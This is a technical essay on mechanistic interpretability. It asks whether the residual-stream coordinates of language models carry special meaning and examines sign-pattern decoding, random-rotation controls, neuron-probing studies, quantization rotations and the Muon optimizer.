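| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 0.792 | 0.978 | 59.5% |

The patterns do much better than any single coordinate, so most of their accuracy comes from combining the signs of many coordinates. In Gemma, an average of fewer than two coordinates per category reach 0.75. That is too few to produce an AUC of 0.975, so the patterns probably also included weaker coordinates.

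Nalagatla also trained a linear probe for each category. The probes averaged 0.9997, compared with 0.9814 for the signs, and Nalagatla concludes from this gap of 0.018 that learning a rotation gains almost nothing. But in a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, like that of Qwen 3.5-4B, about 4,600 tokens from outside the category would outrank the average member with signs, compared with about 75 with a probe. Some of those tokens may belong to the category but be missing from the anchor list.

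The comparison with SAEs used Gemma Scope 2, which Google released for its Gemma models. On one layer of Gemma 3-4B, sign patterns had a mean AUC of 0.952, the best single SAE feature had 0.824, and a trained classifier that combined 20 SAE features had 0.958. Comparing about 200 coordinates with one SAE feature favours the signs, and the margin also depended on the setup. When Nalagatla and colleagues put the usual start-of-text marker before each token in October and tested both methods on held-out anchors, the signs scored 0.990 and the best SAE feature 0.971.

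They also used both methods to classify whole documents, such as news articles by topic. With one feature each, the SAE reached 89.1% accuracy and the sign patterns 83.7%. With 50 features, both reached about 94.5%. This tie is more impressive because the sign patterns in this test came from the unembedding matrix alone, without training anything or running the model.

### What random axes would give

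Nalagatla included several controls. Random sets of 50 anchors produced lower scores than all 175 real categories. In models with random weights, the best single coordinates averaged only 0.60 to 0.68. A few MLP neurons in the trained models closely matched a sign pattern, but none did after Nalagatla shuffled the neurons' output weights. When Nalagatla moved the signs of the final vector to random coordinates, the model's original top prediction never stayed in the top five.

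These controls show that the categories are real, that training creates them, and that each sign has to stay with its own coordinate. But they would give the same results if the native axes were arbitrary. A model with random weights would not be expected to place animals close together in any set of axes, and shuffling weights or signs destroys a direction whatever the axes are. A random rotation, by contrast, would change only the axes.

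Sign patterns can survive a rotation because the signs on random axes measure the angle between two vectors. Suppose two vectors are t degrees apart. An axis splits the plane that contains them along a line, with positive values on one side and negative values on the other. The vectors get different signs only if this line passes between them, and a line at a random angle does so with probability t/180. The expected share of axes on which they agree is therefore

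1 − t/180.

Two vectors 60 degrees apart have the same sign on two thirds of the axes, while unrelated vectors, which are about 90 degrees apart, have the same sign on half. With 2,560 axes, these shares vary by chance by only about one percentage point, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

This result is well known in computer science. Charikar, in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, used it to compress vectors into short strings of bits that preserve their similarity. *Differential Privacy with Random Projections and Sign Random Projections* (2023) gives the error of the resulting angle estimate. For two vectors 60 degrees apart and 2,560 independent random axes, the estimate has a standard deviation of 1.7 degrees.

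The same reasoning applies to whole categories. Suppose we measure every token's vector from the vocabulary mean, and two animals are typically 80 degrees apart, only slightly closer than unrelated tokens. If the rest of each vector is Gaussian noise, a typical animal will have the category's usual sign on about 84% of the 200 random axes that best separate animals, while other tokens will have it on about 50%. Because these matches are roughly independent, counting them across the 200 axes gives an almost perfect AUC. We should therefore expect high scores from sign patterns in any axes, as long as training has placed related tokens slightly closer together.

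This also explains the unsupervised results. Nalagatla started from 1,500 random tokens, found the 20 tokens whose signs agreed most with each, and built a pattern from the coordinates on which all 20 agreed. Every starting token yielded a valid feature by the paper's criteria. Charikar's method likewise finds a vector's nearest neighbours from its signs, but with random axes.

The paper also contains something close to a rotation test. Attention layers multiply the stream by learned matrices to produce keys and values, which have their own axes. Sign patterns could also detect the categories in the keys and values, and in the October version they did so about as well as in the stream. Nalagatla and colleagues conclude that these matrices preserve axis-aligned structure, but sign patterns may work in many sets of axes. The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the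 matrices aren't rotations and training could have aligned features with the new axes too.

### Predicting the next token without magnitudes

Keeping only the signs of the final vector changes its direction less than one might think. The cosine of the angle between a vector and its signs is the mean absolute value of its entries divided by their root mean square. For Gaussian entries this is about 0.80, or an angle of 37 degrees. Entries look Gaussian after a random rotation, so the cosine would be about the same in random axes. Heavy tails lower it. With 2,559 Gaussian coordinates of standard deviation 1 and one coordinate equal to 50, the cosine falls to 0.58. Predicting from the signs alone might therefore work better after a rotation than in the native axes.

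People who design sign-based codes often rotate their data before taking the signs. *On the Needs for Rotations in Hypercubic Quantization Hashing* (Morvan, Souloumiac and colleagues, 2018) studies codes that give each principal component one bit, even though the first component varies far more than the last. It proves that, for Gaussian data, a rotation that evens out the variances minimizes a bound on the chance that a value falls close to zero, where a small change can flip its sign. Native coordinates differ less in variance than principal components do, but outlier dimensions could cause a similar problem.

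Nalagatla also found that using only the 800 largest coordinates improved the predictions of all four models, and took this to mean that small coordinates act as noise. In a model with 2,560 coordinates, random axes would show the same improvement, because dropping the smallest entries of a Gaussian vector raises the cosine between the vector and its signs from 0.80 to 0.86. In the two wider models, keeping only 800 Gaussian entries would slightly lower the cosine, but predictions still improved. The improvement in those two models is probably a real effect of the native axes, but heavy tails could produce it even if the coordinates had no meaning.

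### Probe weights and independent coordinates

Nalagatla argues that the trained probes also support the native axes, because they learned nearly the same pattern as the sign method. On coordinates that scored above 0.7, 99.9% of the probes' weights had the same sign as most category members. The October version reports 91% to 98%.

But the signs would match in rotated axes too. Suppose a model has two coordinates, category members differ from the average token by (1, 2), and the probe's weights are (2, 3). The signs match on both coordinates. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the difference becomes (−0.71, 2.12) and the weights become (−0.71, 3.54), so the signs still match on both. If the angle between two vectors is t degrees, their signs match on a fraction 1 − t/180 of random axes. The fraction is higher among axes where the category differs strongly from the average token, which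 are the ones Nalagatla checked.

A better sign of axis alignment would be a probe that puts most of its weight on a few coordinates. The October comparison covered 306 to 493 coordinates per category, so these categories are spread across many coordinates. However, De Varda and colleagues found that probe weights were more concentrated in the native axes than in rotated ones.

Nalagatla also trained small neural networks that could combine coordinates nonlinearly. They did no better than the linear probes, so a linear probe is enough to read the categories. This isn't evidence for any particular set of axes, because both kinds of classifier can learn weights that undo a rotation.

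Another argument is that the coordinates seem independent. Nalagatla measured the mutual information between their signs, which is the number of bits that knowing one coordinate's sign provides about another's. The maximum is 1 bit, and the average over 1,000 random pairs was below 0.006 bits in every model. For two Gaussian coordinates with a small correlation r, this mutual information is about 0.29 r², so 0.006 bits corresponds to a correlation of 0.14.

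Random axes could easily score this low. If the stream's variance is spread evenly over k directions, two random axes typically have a correlation of about 1/√k, which gives 0.29/k bits. This is below 0.006 when k is more than about 50. If a few outlier dimensions held most of the variance, random axes would look less independent than native ones, but rescaling the coordinates before the rotation would remove this difference.

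We would expect very low mutual information in a model with thousands of coordinates, with or without superposition, so the low values are weak evidence for Nalagatla's view that real models don't operate under the pressure that produces superposition. Mutual information was 0.045 to 0.095 bits in small toy models with five coordinates, and it fell to 0.005 bits in one with 20. Rare features also barely affect the measure. Fifty animal tokens make up 0.02% of a vocabulary of 248,000, so they could share an entire sign pattern without noticeably changing an average over all tokens.

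### Flipping the signs

The most direct evidence that the model uses these patterns comes from changing them while it runs. Nalagatla set each coordinate in a category's pattern to the opposite of its expected sign, keeping its magnitude, at every token position in a late layer. Nalagatla then measured the change in the model's average score for next tokens from that category.

The three controls were giving the same coordinates their expected signs, flipping coordinates that were in another category's pattern but not in the tested category's, and flipping an equal number of random coordinates. The table shows the results for colour words.

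| Model | Opposite signs | Expected signs | Another category's coordinates | Random coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | −11.8 | −2.7 | −0.2 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 3-4B | −24.3 | +2.1 | −1.5 | −4.1 |
| Mistral 7B | −7.0 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | −7.4 | −1.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

Results for the other four categories were mostly similar, with two failures. Scores for animals in Mistral fell barely more than they did with random flips, and scores for countries in Qwen3-32B rose slightly. Overall, the patterns clearly affect the output, and the effect is fairly specific to the category.

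The expected-sign control can't show that signs matter and magnitudes don't, because imposing the expected signs flips fewer coordinates than imposing the opposite signs. Nalagatla calls the control magnitude-matched because it uses the same coordinates with the same magnitudes. But if 400 of 500 coordinates already have the expected sign, imposing the opposite signs flips 400 of them, while imposing the expected signs flips only 100. Nalagatla acknowledges in the October version that most of the coordinates already have the expected signs.

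The intervention also doesn't show that the axes matter. Flipping a coordinate from h to −h subtracts 2h from it, so flipping hundreds of coordinates adds one large vector that points away from the category. Flipping a sign pattern found in a rotated basis would also push the stream away from the category. In Qwen3-32B, the flip worked at layer 60 of 64 but not at layer 48. After layer 60, few layers remain that could restore the category before the unembedding converts the stream to logits.

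Nalagatla found that flipping the signs of coordinates had an effect only when about 200 to 500 were flipped. If single coordinates were meaningful units, we might expect flipping a few to have some effect. A direction with no relation to the axes would also show little effect from a few flips. In a model with 2,560 coordinates, the largest entry of a random direction accounts for only about 0.5% of its squared length, the largest 200 for about 38%, and the largest 500 for about 64%. Nalagatla concludes that the whole group of coordinates is the causal unit, which implies that a single coordinate isn't.

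### Labels that change between layers

In the June version, the coordinates that detect a category differ from layer to layer. Nalagatla measured the overlap between the sets at two layers by dividing the number of coordinates in both sets by the number in either, and the average was 0.042. For example, coordinate 847 might detect animals at layer 24 and something else at layer 8. Nalagatla infers that each layer rewrites the stream into its own coordinate system.

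This counts somewhat against the idea that training gives coordinates a meaning. Layers add to the stream without erasing what is there, so a coordinate that represents animals should usually keep that role for many layers. The outlier dimensions do tend to persist across layers.

A simpler explanation is that each category has a direction that turns gradually and has no special relation to the axes. Many of the direction's entries are then about equally large, so a modest turn can change which ones pass the threshold. Suppose each set holds 64 of 2,560 coordinates, about as many as Nalagatla found at layer 24 of Qwen 3.5-4B. With random axes, two directions 66 degrees apart would give an overlap of about 0.05, while unrelated directions would give about 0.01. An overlap of 0.042 could therefore come from directions that are still clearly related.

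The results of the document test in the October version fit this explanation better than the idea that each layer has a new coordinate system. When the classifier could use 50 features, the same sign patterns, taken from the unembedding matrix, did as well as separately trained SAEs at layers 19, 25 and 32 of Gemma. At layer 5, they were about three percentage points behind. However, the researchers chose features and fitted a new classifier at each layer, which could hide some changes between layers.

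### Good enough is still useful

Most of these objections concern whether the native axes are special, but the June paper claims only that they suffice in practice for reading features, not that they are the only or the best ones. The evidence for this is good. Building the table of signs takes about 20 minutes on a single GPU, and at one bit per coordinate, the whole vocabulary of Qwen3-32B takes up 93 megabytes for one layer. Even if random axes work equally well, the native ones are the most convenient because they require no extra step.

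Reading signs takes little compute, so it could also help with safety monitoring. Nalagatla and colleagues used labelled examples to find which signs are associated with toxic text. Across eight models, counting these signs detected toxic text with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93 at the best layer, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 for trained probes. A version that needs only a few words about weapons and violence separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.99 in early layers, though with just ten prompts in each group. Such a monitor can work even if individual coordinates have no meaning of their own.

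The papers go further and say that the remaining task is to catalogue what each coordinate encodes. If random axes do as well as the native ones, one could compile an equally good catalogue for any of infinitely many rotations, and the entry for coordinate 847 would describe an arbitrary direction in the stream. The October version also drops the statement that the native basis may be neither unique nor optimal, and calls axis alignment "the precondition a sign decoder exploits". The formula for random axes shows that a sign decoder doesn't need axis alignment.

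### The missing experiment

The rotation control would be easy to run. Nalagatla's method already stores a table with a vector for every token, so one would multiply this table by a random rotation, take the signs, and repeat the procedure, including the choice of coordinates. For Qwen 3.5-4B, each multiplication should take seconds on a GPU. A hundred rotations would give a range of scores to compare with the score from the original coordinates.

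Rotating the activations without first centring and rescaling them could make the native axes look better than they are. Suppose one of 2,560 coordinates always equals 100 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. In the native axes, only that coordinate's sign is uninformative. After a random rotation, the constant shifts a typical axis by about 2, and an axis shifted by 2 has the same sign for 98% of tokens. Subtracting the mean before rotating removes this shift, and *Bilinear Random Projections for Locality-Sensitive Binary Codes* (2015) also assumes centred data when it takes signs on random axes. One should also rescale the coordinates to equal variance before rotating. Running the test with and without these steps would show how much of any advantage of the native axes comes from outliers.

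Centring requires replacing the usual threshold, because a coordinate that is positive for half the vocabulary can score at most 0.75, even if it is positive for every animal, so very few would pass. One could instead keep the 200 best coordinates in each set of axes, choosing them with half of the anchors and testing them on the other half.

The AUC of the full pattern is so close to 1 that it would probably be almost the same on native and rotated axes. The score of the best single coordinate and the number of coordinates needed to reach an AUC of, say, 0.95 would be more sensitive measures. If it takes 20 native coordinates but 200 rotated ones, training has concentrated the categories on the native axes, and a catalogue of coordinates would be worth making. Given the small advantage that de Varda and colleagues found, a much smaller difference seems more likely.

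The intervention would flip sign patterns in native and rotated axes, with the changes scaled to the same length. If flipping 20 native coordinates lowered a category's score while flipping 20 rotated ones had no effect, that would be good evidence that the model itself uses the native axes.

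## What can be claimed about a single coordinate?

The claim about sign patterns is that the native axes reveal categories, so testing it requires a comparison with rotated axes. Other claims about coordinates need other comparisons. Suppose an analyst notices that coordinate 214 tends to be high when a sentence has a plural subject. "Coordinate 214 represents grammatical number" could mean any of six things, listed roughly from weak to strong.

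| Claim about the coordinate | Control |
|---|---|
| Its values are statistically unusual | The same statistic on randomly rotated axes |
| It carries information about number | The best of equally many random axes, on held-out data |
| It is the best place to read number | The best axis that any rotation can produce |
| It encodes nothing but number | Varied data, from sources unlike the original one |
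| The model uses it for number | An intervention, compared with equally large changes in random directions |
| It means the same elsewhere | Other layers, checkpoints and training runs |

A coordinate can pass a stronger test and still fail a weaker one. For example, the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B are unusual and the model depends on them, but they carry almost no information about the text.

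### Choosing a fair control

The claim about information depends on how many random axes are used for comparison. In the earlier example with 768 uncorrelated coordinates, the best random axis had a correlation of about 0.12 with the target, while a single random axis would average about 0.03 in absolute value. An analyst who searches all the coordinates, finds one with a correlation of 0.12 and compares it with a single random direction will see a fourfold advantage that comes only from the search. In the tests by de Varda and colleagues, native coordinates did slightly better than an equal number of random axes and much worse than the best rotation.

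An intervention needs a control of equal size. If coordinate 214 has the value 30, setting it to zero subtracts a vector of length 30. The control should therefore subtract a vector of length 30 in a random direction, which changes each of 4,096 coordinates by only about 0.5. Zeroing another coordinate whose value is 0.2 is a much weaker test because it subtracts a vector of length only 0.2.

Even changes of equal length may not be comparable. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that estimates of a change's effect on the output based on ordinary length are off by a factor of about fifty, depending on the change's direction. In its six models, the directions with the most variance had no causal effect where variance was concentrated, so a coordinate's large variance doesn't show that the model uses it. An analyst should test many random directions, including some with as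 much variance as the coordinate, and report the whole range of effects.

A large, specific effect can still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this for activation patching, which copies part of a model's activity on one input into its activity on another, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They patched a single direction in a model identifying a sentence's indirect object. The patch changed the model's predictions substantially, but it did so by activating a normally dormant pathway.

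The same thing could happen with a coordinate. Suppose direction u tracks number but no later layer reads it, direction w affects the output but has zero activation on all ordinary text, and coordinate 214 points halfway between them.

| | Value along u | Value along w | Coordinate 214 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular sentence | −1 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Plural sentence | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Singular sentence with the plural's coordinate | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |

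Copying the coordinate raises w to 1, which never happens in normal use, and so changes the output. The analyst would conclude that the model reads number from coordinate 214, although it never uses that information in normal use. Patching random directions wouldn't expose the mistake, because most of them would have little effect. It would help to check whether the later layers that respond to the patch receive inputs within their normal range.

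### Looking for neurons in hidden states

Researchers studied individual dimensions of language models' hidden states before transformers became standard. They usually called these dimensions neurons, whether or not each had its own nonlinearity.

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) studied translation and language models built from LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property such as part of speech from a word's hidden state, then ranked the neurons by the size of their classifier weights. Some of the top neurons looked easy to interpret. The ten words that most activated neuron 1925 in an English–French model were nine months and "presidential". The activation of neuron 1903 rose from strongly negative at the start of a sentence to strongly positive at the end.

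To test the ranking, they kept only some of the neurons and measured the classifier's accuracy before and after retraining it on those neurons. These are the results for English parts of speech in the translation model.

| Neurons kept | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | – |
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |

The original classifier had learned to rely on the top neurons, so it was bound to do badly without them. The retrained classifiers are better evidence, and they did nearly as well with the bottom fifth of the neurons as with the top fifth. Part of speech is therefore available almost everywhere in the hidden state. However, guessing each word's most common tag gives 91.6% accuracy, so much of the classifier's success may come from recognizing words.

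Dalvi and colleagues also looked for neurons that recur across models. They trained three models on different data and ranked each neuron by its best correlation with any neuron in another model. Removing the top 50 neurons, 2.5% of the total, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 BLEU points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5. Removing high-variance neurons did less damage, so the size of the change to the activations probably doesn't explain the whole effect. This is good evidence that models share important neurons. But these models were LSTMs, which apply a nonlinearity to each hidden unit. That ties their neurons to the axes, as in an MLP, so the finding doesn't carry over to residual coordinates.

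In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues applied the ranking method to transformers, including BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. They counted every dimension of each layer's output as a neuron, which gave BERT 9,984 neurons. A classifier using 400 of them predicted parts of speech with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 96.0% when using all of them.

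A classifier that labels parts of speech well from 400 neurons doesn't show that BERT stores parts of speech in those neurons. A classifier trained on 400 random axes might do fairly well too, because 400 random directions typically preserve the distance between two vectors to within about 4%. Durrani and colleagues compared their top neurons with random neurons, but not with neurons from a rotated model. When they kept 20% of the neurons without retraining, accuracy on parts of speech was 90.2% with the top neurons and 28.5% with random ones. On the more complex task of labelling each word's grammatical role in detail, the scores were much closer, at 75.1% and 71.1%.

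BERT is also an imperfect test case for residual coordinates in newer models. It normalizes the stream itself after each layer's addition, with a separate gain for each coordinate. The direct path has no matrix after the normalization to absorb those gains, so the rotation argument doesn't fully apply.

### Encoded or used?

By 2021, researchers had used several ways of ranking neurons, usually judging each by the accuracy of the classifier that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated the ranking from the classifier. They studied multilingual BERT with 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer, and compared three rankings:

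- by the weights of a linear classifier
- by a greedy search for the neurons most useful to a classifier that assumes Gaussian values
- by the difference between a neuron's average values for two categories, such as past and present tense, with no classifier at all

In about half of the combinations, one classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than another did with its best ranking. High accuracy can therefore reflect a good classifier rather than well-chosen neurons.

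They then changed the neurons and had the model predict the word. They could usually zero 200 to 400 of a layer's 768 neurons without changing the output. Moving neurons towards their average values for another category worked much better. For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving 50 neurons changed 49% of the predictions. In 37% of all cases, the model made the intended error of predicting the same word with the wrong gender. Zeroing 50 neurons chosen the same way changed 1% of predictions and never produced that error.

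Ranking neurons by the difference in averages was usually the best way to find neurons that the model uses, but it usually helped classifiers less than the other two rankings did. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that encoded and used information overlap but aren't the same. Their study improves on the earlier ones because it tests use directly and checks that the effect is specific.

Antverg and Belinkov's controls were random and reversed rankings of native neurons. Their ranking by averages puts the neurons with the largest differences between masculine and feminine words first, so moving the top 50 also changes the representation more than moving 50 random ones. Rotated axes might work equally well. In a random set of 768 axes, the 50 largest entries of a direction hold about a third of its squared length. Antverg and Belinkov moved the top neuron by eight times the difference in averages,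 with smaller multiples further down the list. Steps that large along those 50 rotated axes could easily change a word's gender. The experiment supports the claim that the model uses the direction between masculine and feminine, but not the claim that native neurons are better than rotated axes for finding it.

### A meaning that changes with the data

All of these studies labelled neurons using particular collections of text. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, in which a neuron appears to encode one simple concept but actually encodes something far more complex. The sentences that activate the neuron most strongly may show an obvious pattern in one dataset and a different, equally obvious pattern in another.

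They traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly to the data, because common text datasets cover only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Suppose a coordinate is high for both song titles and chemical names. Its top examples will all be song titles in a dataset of music reviews and chemical names in a dataset of patents. An analyst using either dataset could describe the examples correctly and still miss the other category.

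The illusion also affects linear combinations of neurons, so we can't avoid it by replacing coordinates with other directions. It weakens some comparisons with random axes, because human judges may miss a real advantage of native coordinates if random directions produce convincing patterns in a narrow dataset.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives a partial answer for MLP neurons that promote a particular next token. These neurons should behave more consistently than general ones, and the prompts came from at least two parts of the Pile, a collection of text from many sources. However, the study looked only at the top of each neuron's range, and it acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. Testing a coordinate's middle and low values would also be useful, because a claim that it encodes only number applies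 to those values too.

No finite set of texts can prove that a coordinate encodes only number. But finding that it is polysemantic wouldn't undermine the weaker claim that it carries an unusually large amount of information about number.

### Rotating a finished model

A more general objection is that no claim about a coordinate can matter, because we can rotate the residual stream of a trained model without changing what the model computes. *QuaRot* uses such rotations for quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time.

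Outlier coordinates make quantization difficult. Four-bit quantization can use 15 evenly spaced levels, from −7 to 7 times a step size. If a vector has one coordinate equal to 100 and 4,095 others of about 1, the step size has to be about 14 to include the largest value. Values below about 7, half a step, then round to zero, including all 4,095 of the smaller coordinates.

QuaRot rotates the stream with a randomized Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1/√d or −1/√d. This spreads the value of 100 evenly, adding 1.56 or −1.56 to each of the 4,096 coordinates. The largest value is then about 5 and the step about 0.7, so rounding does not erase ordinary values. The MLP inputs in the tenth layer of LLaMA2-7B had clear outliers before the rotation and none after it. With everything reduced to four bits, the perplexity of LLaMA2-70B rose by at most 0.47, and the model kept 99% of its zero-shot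 accuracy.

MLP neurons are harder to rotate than residual-stream coordinates. QuaRot folds the residual stream's rotation into the neighbouring weights, so this rotation adds no computation when the model runs. For MLP activations, it has to add a rotation after the nonlinearity and compute it every time the model runs.

Some rotations are better for quantization than others. *DFRot* (2024) compares the rounding errors on individual tokens in LLaMA models with no rotation, random rotations and Hadamard rotations, and refines the rotation to handle massive activations. The choice of axes can therefore matter a great deal for quantization even when it doesn't change the function the model computes.

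These methods show that a finished model does not need an outlier to lie on an axis, because rotating the model removes all the outlier coordinates without damaging it. The direction that each coordinate pointed along is still there, and later layers read it as before. As with coordinate 275, removing that direction from the rotated model has the same effect as zeroing the coordinate in the original. An analyst who has shown that the model uses coordinate 214 for number can therefore keep the claim, as long as it is about the direction.

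The rotation is an objection to the claim that the model needs a particular axis, but not to the claim that training put something on that axis. Even if the rotated model's coordinates no longer match grammatical properties better than random axes do, the original model's coordinates did, and that needs an explanation. Someone who received only the rotated copy might even be able to recover the original outlier axes by searching for the directions along which activity has the heaviest tails.

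### Which coordinate is it?

The rotations in QuaRot require folding the normalization gains into the weights first. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that if the gains are left in place, the only changes of basis still allowed are signed permutations, unless two coordinates have identical gains in every normalization layer. Sweeney checked five public models and found no such pair. The stored gains therefore distinguish the native axes, although folding them into the weights removes this distinction without changing the function.

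Reordering and sign flips alone make a coordinate's number ambiguous. Coordinate 17 in one model can be the negative of coordinate 203 in another model that computes the same function. Sweeney tested this with fine-tuning weights that made a Qwen model 94.5% accurate at classifying sentiment. Sweeney changed the order and signs of the model's coordinates, then converted the fine-tuning weights to match. Accuracy was 94.4% when the conversion included both changes, but 52.3%, close to guessing, when it left out the sign flips.

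Coordinate numbers are fairly reliable across models fine-tuned from the same base model. When Sweeney matched coordinates between such models, 96.2% to 100% of them matched the coordinate with the same number. Between separately pretrained models, only 0.5% to 3.1% had a match that stayed the same across different sets of prompts. This is consistent with *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, which reports nearly random rotations between training runs. Anyone claiming that a coordinate means the same thing in other models therefore needs to specify which models.

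A coordinate may not keep its meaning through fine-tuning, or even from one layer to another in the same model. In the 12-layer models that Oskin trained, concept directions turned together from layer to layer, and a single rotation, fitted without using the concepts, predicted their new positions with an R² of 0.93. An analyst who labels coordinate 214 at layer 4 should therefore test the label again at layer 8, even though both layers add to the same stream.

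### Privilege defined by function

Guda, who wrote *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, starts from the model's output instead of its coordinates. When a model predicts "Paris", the unembedding row for "Paris" gives a direction in the stream. Guda calls this the prediction direction and uses it to split the stream into four parts at right angles:

- P, the part along the prediction direction
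- D, the few directions with the most variance across prompts once P is gone
- S, the directions with the next most variance
- F, the thousands of directions that remain

Guda studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On short questions with one-word answers, D had an effective dimension of about 4 in the instruction-tuned models, whether the stream had 2,880 or 8,192 coordinates. The effective dimension was higher on more varied prompts, so it also depends on what the model has to distinguish.

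Guda tested function by applying a fixed random rotation within one part of the stream at every step while the model wrote a continuation. The control rotated a random 12-dimensional subspace. The table shows averages for ten instruction-tuned models.

| Part rotated | Tokens before the output changed | Outputs with a different kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1.2 | 42.3% |
| S | 5.6 | 8.8% |
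| Random subspace | 22.9 | 1.5% |

After a rotation in D, a model asked to continue a story might begin by offering to help with it. After a rotation in S, it usually continued the story but with different events. Rotating the strongest directions within F had about the same effect as rotating S, so Guda treats the parts as divisions of a continuum rather than separate systems.

However, rotating D usually changes the stream by much more than rotating a random set of 12 directions. D holds the most variance by definition, while the random set holds about 0.3% of the squared length in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. Guda acknowledges that the random control isn't entirely clean. The result also seems to conflict with *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, which found inert high-variance directions. The two studies may be measuring variance over different things, since a few tokens with massive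 activations can dominate the variance over all tokens.

Guda also emphasizes that the prediction direction is 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variance. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular to them, since it is typically about 89 degrees from any one axis and about 87 degrees from a set of 12. The measured angles rule out close alignment, but they aren't evidence that a mechanism keeps the two apart. Oskin warns that angles near 90 degrees are easy to over-interpret in high dimensions and compares each result with a matched control.

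Oskin's own intervention is a better example of a controlled test of function. The 10-degree turn towards the unembedding's directions did 64 times as much damage as a random one, but only 1.05 times as much when Oskin stopped attention from mixing the tokens. The damage therefore comes from mixing tokens along directions that affect the prediction.

Guda and Oskin both call the directions that the output reads "privileged", but this sense of the word doesn't depend on the native axes. Rotating the whole model turns the unembedding rows along with the stream, so every angle and variance that Guda measured stays the same. The prediction direction also changes whenever the model predicts a different token, so it isn't a fixed axis. Guda proposes that privileged geometry should at least be statistically distinct from the rest of the stream, and argues that the ordering around the prediction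 direction is also tied to behaviour. One way to check would be to build the same four parts around the direction of a token that the model didn't predict, a test Guda lists as still to be done.

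## Would models trained without a preferred basis be easier to interpret?

Adam's separate step sizes single out the native axes, so one response is to train with an optimizer that doesn't favor any axes. This was impractical for a long time because transformers learn so slowly with gradient descent. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes updates that don't depend on the choice of axes, and it usually trains language models faster than Adam. Models trained this way might have fewer coordinates that mislead interpretability researchers, but they might also lack a few useful ones.

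### Muon's update

Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. It keeps a running sum M of past gradients, as gradient descent with momentum does, and takes its singular value decomposition, UΣVᵀ. It then sets every nonzero singular value to 1 and moves the weights along −UVᵀ. Rotating the rows or columns of M doesn't interfere with this. If R and S are orthogonal, then

R M Sᵀ = (R U) Σ (S V)ᵀ.

The singular values are unchanged, so the new step is (R U)(S V)ᵀ = R (U Vᵀ) Sᵀ, which is the old step rotated. *Muon-C* (2026), which adapts Muon to image networks, relies on this property for both rows and columns. Both matter for the residual stream, because rotating it multiplies the matrices that read from it on one side and the matrices that write to it on the other.

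An example adapted from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, shows the difference from Adam. Suppose a matrix must store two facts, that Paris is the capital of France and that Rome is the capital of Italy. Each fact has its own input and output coordinate, and the training text mentions France three times as often as Italy. The gradient is then a diagonal 2 × 2 matrix with entries 3 and 1. The table shows what happens if we rotate both the inputs and the outputs by 45 degrees. It leaves out the learning rate and the minus sign, and semicolons separate the rows of each matrix.

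| | Gradient | Adam's first step | Muon's first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | (3, 0; 0, 1) | (1, 0; 0, 1) | (1, 0; 0, 1) |
| Rotated axes | (2, 1; 1, 2) | (1, 1; 1, 1) | (1, 0; 0, 1) |
| Rotated axes, turned back | (3, 0; 0, 1) | (2, 0; 0, 0) | (1, 0; 0, 1) |

In the original axes, the model learns the two facts equally fast with either optimizer. In the rotated axes, it learns only about Paris from Adam's step, while Muon's step is the same as before. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that a one-layer memory trained with Muon learns frequent and rare facts at balanced rates whatever the embeddings are, whereas with Adam the balance depends on the embeddings.

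Calculating singular values at every step would be too slow, so Muon approximates the result with a method called Newton–Schulz iteration. One version divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries and then repeats

M → 2M − 1.5 (M Mᵀ) M + 0.5 (M Mᵀ)² M

five times. Each round keeps U and V the same and pushes the singular values towards 1. Very small values don't get there. Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, calculate that a singular value of 0.003 or less is still no larger than 0.1 after five rounds. But this error depends only on the singular values, so the approximation commutes with rotations too.

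### What stays on AdamW

Magakyan and colleagues name Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, three large open-weight models, as examples of training with Muon. But Muon usually trains only some of a model's parameters. *MuonIO* (2026) says that standard implementations use AdamW for the embedding table and the unembedding. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports doing this and also using AdamW for the normalization gains and a few biases and gating factors. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on another large model, describes nearly the same division. According to *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025), bias terms are trained with AdamW even when variants of Muon are used.

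The embeddings and gains matter most because they act directly on residual coordinates. Each token's embedding is a residual-stream vector, so AdamW gives each of its coordinates a separate step size. The same is true of the unembedding, and the gains have one weight per coordinate. In the GPT-2-scale model where coordinate 275 came to track word frequency, this seems to have started with the embedding of "the" and the unembedding weights of common tokens. Standard Muon training would also have used AdamW for both.

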